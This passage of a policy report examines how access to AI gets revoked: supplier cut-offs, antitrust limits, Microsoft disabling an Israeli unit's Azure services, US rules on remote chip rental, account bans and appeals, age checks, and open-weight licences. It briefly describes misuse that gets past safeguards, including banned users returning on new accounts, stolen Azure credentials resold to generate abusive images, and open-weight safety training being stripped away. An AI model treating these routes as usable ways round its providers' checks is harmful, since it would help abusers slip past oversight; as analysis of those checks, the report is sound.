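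European law offers these customers little extra protection. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let cloud customers switch provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules help customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier ends the service. It is also unclear whether the rules cover a model's API.

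### Refusal to supply under competition law

American companies are normally free to choose their customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, so refusing to supply a customer creates a legal risk mainly when the supplier has monopoly power or is close to acquiring it. Even then, courts rarely order a company to deal with a rival.

The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Aspen Skiing*. A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full price. The court found against the company because it had given up profitable sales, apparently to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko* (2004) the court described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

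In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a refusal to supply is an abuse if three conditions hold:

- It is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that wants access.
- The supplier has no objective justification.
- The product is indispensable, with no realistic substitute.

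In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Google's Android Auto that a dominant company's refusal to give access to its platform can be unlawful even if access is not indispensable, provided the company built the platform for others to use. Developers build APIs for outside customers, so this test might suit AI models better than the one in *Bronner*. The customer would still have to show that the developer was dominant.

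Cursor would probably have lost under either system. It could buy comparable models from Anthropic and Google, and it had Grok. As in *Aspen Skiing*, OpenAI was ending an arrangement that presumably made money, but it let Cursor's users continue to buy access at the standard price. OpenAI could also cite Musk's admission as a justification. A customer would have the best argument if one developer had a model far ahead of the rest and reserved it for its own tools.

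Regulators have been more active when an AI company needs access to another company's platform. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December, and that month Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose its own interim measures. A rival chatbot can't easily switch from WhatsApp to another platform, because its users would have to persuade their contacts to move too, whereas a programmer can change models without anyone else's agreement.

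### Protection against a cut-off and what it costs

Cursor's main protection was its range of suppliers, but it also had its own model, Composer, before SpaceX bought the company. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor had adapted Composer from Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, and analysts warned that this origin might create governance problems. Few companies could go as far as Cursor and train a leading model with a partner.

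Analysts cited in the same summary advise companies to insist on change-of-control clauses when they buy AI tools. Such a clause could let a company cancel its subscription if SpaceX bought its coding tool, but it could not make OpenAI keep supplying models to that tool. A toolmaker's promise to refund customers if a named model disappeared would be more useful against this risk.

Switching can be costly even when the replacement comes from the same developer. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a company that sends the model 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million back would pay $200 a month for Terra, up from $65 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-6 Luna would cost only $20, but the company would have to test whether Luna was good enough.

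Switching providers often takes only small programming changes, although some old settings no longer work. Models that customers have adapted with their own training data are harder to replace, because they stop working on the same day as the model they are based on. Popular AI warns that a company cannot really switch if its prompts, project rules and tests work with only one provider. Keeping a second provider ready means regularly running those tests on its models, and paying for that work even if no cut-off happens.

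## Cloud providers and computing power

A company that has a backup model may still depend on one cloud provider for the storage and chips behind both models. The provider can cut that company off without owning either model, as Microsoft did to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025. The US government wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they aren't allowed to buy, so it needs cloud providers to identify their customers.

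### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) describes the alleged surveillance as collecting and analysing millions of mobile phone calls a day. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. The company asked the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm.

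The reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. The records contained evidence about how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services. The reviewers could not learn from them what was in the files unless a Microsoft employee had written about it.

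Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's article and had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He cited the ban on mass surveillance of civilians but did not say that the unit had broken it. He said that Microsoft had discussed the decision with the ministry, but did not mention a notice period or an appeal. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

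The ministry lost only those subscriptions. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and in May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes expected the ministry to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale later that year, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. Smith did not name the AI services involved. Microsoft sells both OpenAI's models and its own through Azure, and could presumably have ended the unit's use of either without involving OpenAI.

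The cut-off probably came too late to affect the archive of phone calls. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data went. Globes later reported that some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google, but did not report whether the archive was among them.

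Microsoft took seven weeks to act, which gave the unit plenty of time to leave. It could have suspended the subscriptions in August, but its only evidence then was a newspaper article about files it had not seen. Even after an immediate suspension, the unit could have started again with another provider. Amazon and Google already supplied the Israeli government through the Nimbus cloud programme, which does not include Microsoft. When the digital-rights group EFF asked Amazon and Google how they were meeting their own human-rights commitments, neither gave a substantive answer.

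### The completed investigation

Covington's final conclusions, which Microsoft published in June 2026, matched those of the previous September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the contents of the data remained unexamined. Microsoft also disclosed that it had provided limited emergency help to support the rescue of hostages after the attacks of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

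Microsoft's headquarters may have had trouble learning about the ministry's work even from its own staff. Globes reported in May that the company had investigated whether its Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of that office, Alon Haimovich, left after the investigation, and several other managers reportedly left too. Microsoft's summary does not mention these departures.

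The new measures partly address this problem. Microsoft will examine national-security contracts more closely before signing them, review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries, and let staff report concerns anonymously. The check before signing may be the most useful, because Microsoft can still ask what the customer intends to do and decline the contract if the answer is unsatisfactory. Once the service is running, the customer can change how it uses it, and Microsoft must again rely on invoices to detect the change.

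Microsoft could learn more by inspecting customers' files, but hospitals, banks and governments use its cloud partly because it promises not to. A provider that keeps this promise will often depend on journalists and whistleblowers to discover misuse, who will miss customers that keep their secrets better than Unit 8200 did.

### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. BIS, the US export-control agency, treated rented computing power like cloud software and did not consider it an export.

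Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of one such arrangement. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Renting gave INF Tech much of the benefit of buying the chips without their having to enter China.

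The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over such rentals, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

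Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has better prospects. It includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

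BIS issued its rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this unusual admission as a sign of disagreement within the government.

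### The 12-million threshold

The rule requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were a newer and faster model, and they would total about three times the threshold even if each counted only as much as an H100.

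Suppose a data centre in Japan rents out H100s. The table applies the new rule to several possible orders.

| Order | Total units | Licence needed under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company rents 700 chips | 11.2 million | No |
| The Shenzhen company rents 800 chips | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents 800 chips | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Two Chinese companies rent 400 chips each | 12.8 million | Yes |
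| The Shenzhen company rents 400 chips at each of two linked data centres | 12.8 million | Yes |
| The Shenzhen company rents 400 chips at each of two unconnected data centres | 6.4 million at each | No |

The rule covers indirect access, so using an intermediary does not avoid the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is required when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

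Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS threatens future export restrictions against those that continue without one. Although BIS cannot switch off chips that an operator already has, it can stop the operator from getting the next generation, which gives operators that expect to replace their chips every few years good reason to comply.

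BIS's legal authority is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The rule instead treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips, even if nobody moves them. This stretches the meaning of "transfer", but BIS probably has a stronger legal case than it had for the order against Claude Fable 5. It clearly has power over exported chips and has long restricted their end uses, whereas Fable 5's users received only the model's answers.

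Because the rule depends on exports and transfers abroad, it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

### Checking the customer behind a large order

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer, however small. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify each customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very large models. A 2023 executive order set the provisional threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations on a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

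The department had not adopted the draft when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021, but it is unclear whether the department still intends to introduce them. The November rule requires checks only around advanced chips and places the duty on both the data centre and the company that supplies it.

Suppose a Singapore company asks the Japanese data centre for 800 H100s for six months. The operator would first check the company's registration papers and proof that the person placing the order may act for it. It would then trace the shareholdings to the ultimate parent, because a licence would be required if that parent had its headquarters in Shenzhen. According to National Law Review, BIS also expects the operator to look for other owners from restricted countries.

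The operator also has to ask what the chips are for and who will receive the resulting model. It can partly check the first answer without reading any files. A customer that keeps 800 tightly connected chips busy for months is probably training a model, so the operator should ask more questions if the customer said it was running a customer-service chatbot. Chip activity doesn't show who will receive the finished model, so the operator mostly has to take the customer's word for that.

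The operator would keep records of customers' answers, because its chip supplier needs them before delivering more chips. If a customer doesn't answer, the operator could lose its own supply, so the safest response is to refuse the order.

### Cost, privacy and evasion

Cost is a weak objection to checking the customer for an order this size. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 750 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month, and a few days of a lawyer's time would add little. Cost was a much stronger objection to the 2024 draft, which would have required the same basic checks for a foreign student renting a small server.

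Privacy is a more serious concern, because data centre operators would hold identity papers and details of private shareholdings that hackers could steal or a government could demand. If the checks are limited to large orders, few individuals would have to hand over such papers. An operator can also verify an owner without reading the customer's data, so the checks are compatible with a promise like Microsoft's. The checks would not have helped expose Unit 8200, because Microsoft already knew who its customer was.

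A customer could split its order among several providers, as in the last row of the table. To address this, BIS's rule counts all restricted customers together and combines linked data centres. But unconnected providers would still need to share customer lists to notice the pattern, and the rule creates no system for doing so. Splitting does slow down training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and do so much more slowly between unconnected sites. It is much less of an obstacle to running many copies of a finished model.

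The 2024 draft also raised a competitive problem, because foreign customers could avoid American checks by using a foreign cloud. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule instead binds whoever has the chips, even an operator that took no part in the original purchase. Customers can still avoid the rule by using clouds that run on Chinese chips. Telepolis.pl describes even the best of these chips as less powerful than Nvidia's and less energy-efficient, so switching to them is still a real disadvantage, but one that will shrink if Huawei and its Chinese rivals catch up.

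The Chip Security Act, in the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Tracking would help only with smuggling, because a tracker could show that a chip was still in Japan but not that a company in Shenzhen was using it remotely.

### What a cut-off can reach

A developer can ban only its own users, but a cloud provider can close the account of anyone who rents its chips to train a new model or run published weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for controlling computing power partly because regulators can measure it and act before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

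The argument is strongest for the largest training runs. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 750 of them, just below the BIS threshold, perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> per second. A Chinese company with a cluster of that size would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would need more than ten such clusters to finish within a year.

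The 750 chips are enough to train smaller models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the 750 chips could complete in about eight months. *Toward a Global Regime* notes that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and therefore recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. The BIS figure is fixed, so companies will be able to train better models below it every year.

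Running the finished model takes only about two operations per weight for each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, so training this model uses as much computing power as about 45 billion answers. The model fits in the memory of two H100s. A company with millions of users needs far more chips, so a cloud provider could seriously disrupt its service by cutting off access. But a small group that wants to write malware or run a surveillance tool can rent two chips almost anywhere, and its use will be below any threshold set high enough to exclude ordinary customers.

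Adapting an existing model can take nearly as little computing power. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a reasoning model this way on 1,000 worked examples, using 16 H100 GPUs for 26 minutes.

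## Individual accounts: misuse bans and age limits

Most revocations affect the holder of a single chatbot account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A provider closing an account has to judge the user correctly and then stop that person from opening another one. Age limits require a similar judgement, because a provider often has to infer from what users type whether they are children.

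### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how a ChatGPT user can lose access. Software scans conversations and behaviour for signs of a violation. Some tools compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and classifiers estimate whether a conversation is dangerous. Trained staff then review what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour.

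Staff need this context because everyday requests, as well as hacking requests, can be innocent or harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the examples of translating a text, modifying code and creating a website.

If staff find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal only afterwards, and OpenAI reviews the appeal itself. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users in the EU can also take certain decisions to an outside dispute-settlement body, but its rulings do not bind OpenAI.

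### Millions of bans and few appeals

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026) with the figures the company gave for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
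| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. Many of the banned accounts may have been fakes that resellers registered in bulk. But the higher success rate of appeals suggests that Anthropic also banned more legitimate users by mistake.

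The number of mistakes is hard to estimate. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans. If the users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone who has lost years of work has more reason to appeal than someone who runs 500 fake accounts. Still, some people with a good case give up, and Anthropic may wrongly reject other people's appeals.

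Social media companies reverse a larger share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the companies' own procedures. Many of those decisions concern individual posts, which are quicker to review than an account's whole history, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, but no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI also files yearly data under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts a warning as a suspension of service, and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several. Readers therefore can't tell from the EU figures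 how many people lost access, and they can't compare the two companies' error rates.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers banned the account for violating the usage policy but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

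Victims' families and people who were at the school dispute this explanation in court. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Complaints filed in September also allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. No court has yet decided who is right.

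After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT, Bond reports. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Closing the first account may have made her harder to watch, because it was the one OpenAI's reviewers knew about.

### Changes after the attack

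O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers them, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence.

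In her letter of 26 February, she said the work on the criteria dated back "several months". OpenAI had therefore probably begun changing them before the attack, but it had not re-examined this account. In March Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026). He said Sam Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

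OpenAI has resisted some outside scrutiny of the case. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order and a US court to dismiss the lawsuits. On 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep the chat logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons.

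Under its own current criteria, OpenAI should have reported this user to the police. But lowering the threshold to report more users also sends officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction or expressing anger they would never act on. Some users may then stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, argues that the companies should be more open instead.

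OpenAI could help settle where the threshold belongs by publishing how many users it refers to police and how often officers find a real threat. O'Leary promised transparency about referrals, but OpenAI's page for the first half of 2026 counts only its child-safety reports and the requests it received from governments. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argues that Canada also needs a regulator with power over such decisions. The privacy commissioner can examine how OpenAI used personal information, but that doesn't cover every question about whether the company should have warned someone.

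### Organised groups that return

If a teenager can return after a ban, an organised group can presumably do so more easily. OpenAI says it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda operations. It has not published how often such groups return, and any rate it did publish would exclude returning groups it failed to recognise.

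Individual cases show that some banned users persist. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the return of "Stop News", a propaganda operation that probably originated in Russia. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other groups of accounts, probably based in China, that reached ChatGPT despite the company's regional block. One had a written social media plan that included keeping backup accounts. An account linked to the other had posted images that also appeared in an operation OpenAI had exposed earlier. OpenAI says this was not enough to prove a connection, so it's unclear whether that group had returned or was new.

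Groups can also divide their work among several providers. Stop News used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group did so.

A ban still removes such a group's accounts and interrupts its work. The loss is probably modest, because OpenAI found that the hackers in its 2025 report had gained no new abilities from its models and mainly saved time on tasks they could already do. The two groups in the June 2026 report also gained little, since most of their posts attracted almost no response. Banning them was sensible, but their failure to reach an audience is not evidence that the bans worked.

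Investigations may be more useful for the information they give other companies. OpenAI shares indicators, such as email addresses or website names, with industry partners. One group had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that it also used for phishing, so a mail provider given this address could look for the same people. Public reports also help. After Anthropic described a propaganda operation it had stopped, OpenAI linked the operation to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before.

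Sharing works best for details that identify a particular operation. A bare list of banned users would spread mistaken bans, which is also a risk when intermediaries coordinate bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which is a good reason to share the evidence along with the name and to tell partners when a ban is overturned.

### Storm-2139 and stolen accounts

Banning an account does little to stop an intruder who is using someone else's. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over misuse of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft calls the wider network Storm-2139. It says the group gathered login credentials that customers had accidentally exposed online, used them to enter the service, and sold access to other people. Those buyers generated harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

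Microsoft's systems registered the requests as coming from paying customers. A know-your-customer check would not have helped, since the customers on record were genuine. Microsoft could cancel a stolen credential, but closing the whole account would have cut off the victim's access and left the thieves free to use another account.

In the lawsuit, the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and members began to blame one another in online chats. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two other people in the United States. Unlike an account ban, a lawsuit can identify people and shut down the site that sells access. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, so a company can use them against only a few groups. Judgments are hard to enforce in some of the defendants' countries, and customers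 will keep exposing credentials by mistake.

### Limits on teenage users

The chat-log ruling also raised the question of age. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A conversation may give a provider good evidence of a user's age, whatever date of birth the user entered.

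Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, has imposed one of the strictest age limits. It faced lawsuits from families, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after long conversations with one of its characters. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that from 25 November it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. Until then it limited them to two hours of such conversations a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories. Character.AI said it would identify under-18s with its own age model and an outside verification company.

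OpenAI is more lenient and lets teenagers use ChatGPT from the age of 13. In January 2026 it began introducing age prediction, which estimates whether a user is an adult based on signs such as the account's age, the hours of use and the user's stated age. If the system estimates that the user is under 18, or cannot tell, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults placed under these limits by mistake can remove them by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

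If a user of Claude says in a conversation that they are under Anthropic's minimum age of 18, the company's software flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes it if staff confirm this. An adult flagged by mistake can therefore lose access to the whole service, whereas at OpenAI they lose access to certain kinds of content until they prove their age.

### Laws on age checks

The main laws in force cover particular dangers, and none of these examples sets a general minimum age for chatbots:

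- In California, a law on companion chatbots has applied since January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break, and take measures to prevent sexually explicit images.
- The United Kingdom has required "highly effective" age checks for online pornography since July 2025, including pornography that an AI tool generates. A box in which users declare that they are 18 is not enough.
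- In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require age checks on AI companions that can produce sexual or other seriously harmful material.

California's test gives operators a reason not to look for minors, because an operator that doesn't look will know about fewer of them. A second California law, due to apply from January 2027, partly addresses this. The person who sets up a device will enter the user's age, and apps will receive an age bracket, making it hard for developers to claim they didn't know. The law does not require a document to prove the age, so the bracket could be wrong if the person enters a false one.

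### One million accounts

OpenAI has not published a full accuracy test of its age prediction system. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The number of adults it wrongly restricts matters just as much.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 10% belong to minors. Its age classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. A third of the people it restricts are adults, even though the classifier is right about 95% of all adults.

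The proportion depends heavily on how many minors use the service. The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only that number.

| Minors' share of accounts | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 25% | 225,000 | 25,000 | 37,500 | 14% |

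This classifier would mostly restrict adults in a tool for accountants and mostly children in a homework app. A provider that requires stronger evidence before flagging an account will wrongly flag fewer adults but miss more minors. It can reasonably accept many wrongly flagged adults if a mistake only hides violent stories until the user sends a selfie. If a flag closes the account, as at Anthropic, someone should review each case first.

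### The privacy cost of proof

Requiring a document from everyone would probably catch more minors, but all 900,000 adults in the example would have to prove their age. With prediction, only the 45,000 adults whom the classifier mistakes for minors would have to. Prediction also intrudes on privacy, because the provider analyses the behaviour of every user, including the 855,000 adults it never restricts. But it mostly uses information the provider already holds, whereas collecting passports creates new records that could be stolen.

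In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack on an outside company that handled customer support might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some users had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. A leak from a chatbot company could be worse if it linked a person's passport to conversations about illness, sex or crime. Some adults also have no suitable document to prove their age, and others would rather give up the service than attach their name to their conversations.

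A selfie reveals less personal information than a passport, but it is a poor test for people near the age limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared age-estimation software on visa photographs in 2014 and 2024, and found that the average error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. An error of three years matters little for a 40-year-old, but it can easily make a 19-year-old appear to be under 18. Young adults are therefore the most likely to need a document as well. A document isn't conclusive either, since a child can use a parent's account after the parent has passed the check.

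Providers could also ask for proof of age without learning who the user is. In July 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app that confirms only that its holder is over 18. Someone still has to check a document once, but the chatbot company never receives it. For a general chatbot that only filters some content, predicting users' ages and offering this check to adults who dispute the prediction seems a better balance than demanding documents from everyone. The case for checking every user is stronger for a service built around sexual material, because failing to detect a minor matters more there and fewer people need the service for work or study.

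## Open-weight models and what cut-off users turn to

Account bans and age checks do not affect people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Customers whom every provider has refused can still use these models, so the effect of a cut-off depends partly on how good the models are.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, or 1.56 terabytes. No laptop can run a model that large, but the files fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Hugging Face could delete the download page, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could share them elsewhere.

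The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily. For this reason, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

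CAISI's test also shows how little control a developer has over who uses its open-weight model. CAISI, a US agency, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai, the model's Beijing-based developer, so Z.ai had no opportunity to refuse CAISI access.

### What a licence can still do

A developer that publishes a model's weights can keep some legal rights over the model. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page sets two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to K3 as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Very large products built on K3 must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to a company that uses K3 only internally.

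The licence has no clause that lets Moonshot terminate it or order anyone to delete the weights. Moonshot could presumably sue a cloud company that ignored the conditions, since the company's permission to use the model depends on them. But Moonshot would first have to discover the breach, identify the company and find a court whose judgment the company had to obey.

Under the licence for Llama 3.2, an older model family from Meta, Meta may end the agreement if a user breaches any term, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. A bank would probably comply because Meta could sue it, but a ransomware gang would not have given Meta its name, and Meta has no way to check whether the gang deleted the model. Meta's newest open model, Muse Glimmer, has a more permissive licence, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) identifies as Apache 2.0. This standard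 software licence describes its copyright grant as irrevocable.

Some open-weight licences contain eligibility rules much like those for hosted models. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model* reports that companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence for any use of Devstral 2. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does not grant people or companies based in the European Union rights to the family's multimodal models, which can process images. Both rules work reasonably well against large firms with lawyers, but neither stops anyone from downloading the files.

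Moonshot's new licence may also give the US government more control over K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that American cloud companies could previously download a Kimi model and sell access to it without an agreement with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is easier to restrict, because the Commerce Department could try to block it as a transaction with a company from a foreign adversary, or the government could sanction Moonshot.

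Many people who use K3 could still lose access to it, because they rely on someone else's machines. Storing the weights in memory takes about 20 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $29,000 a month at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour. A company can afford that if it needs to, but most individuals would use a cloud service that a government could order to cut them off.

### Blocking DeepSeek's app but not its model

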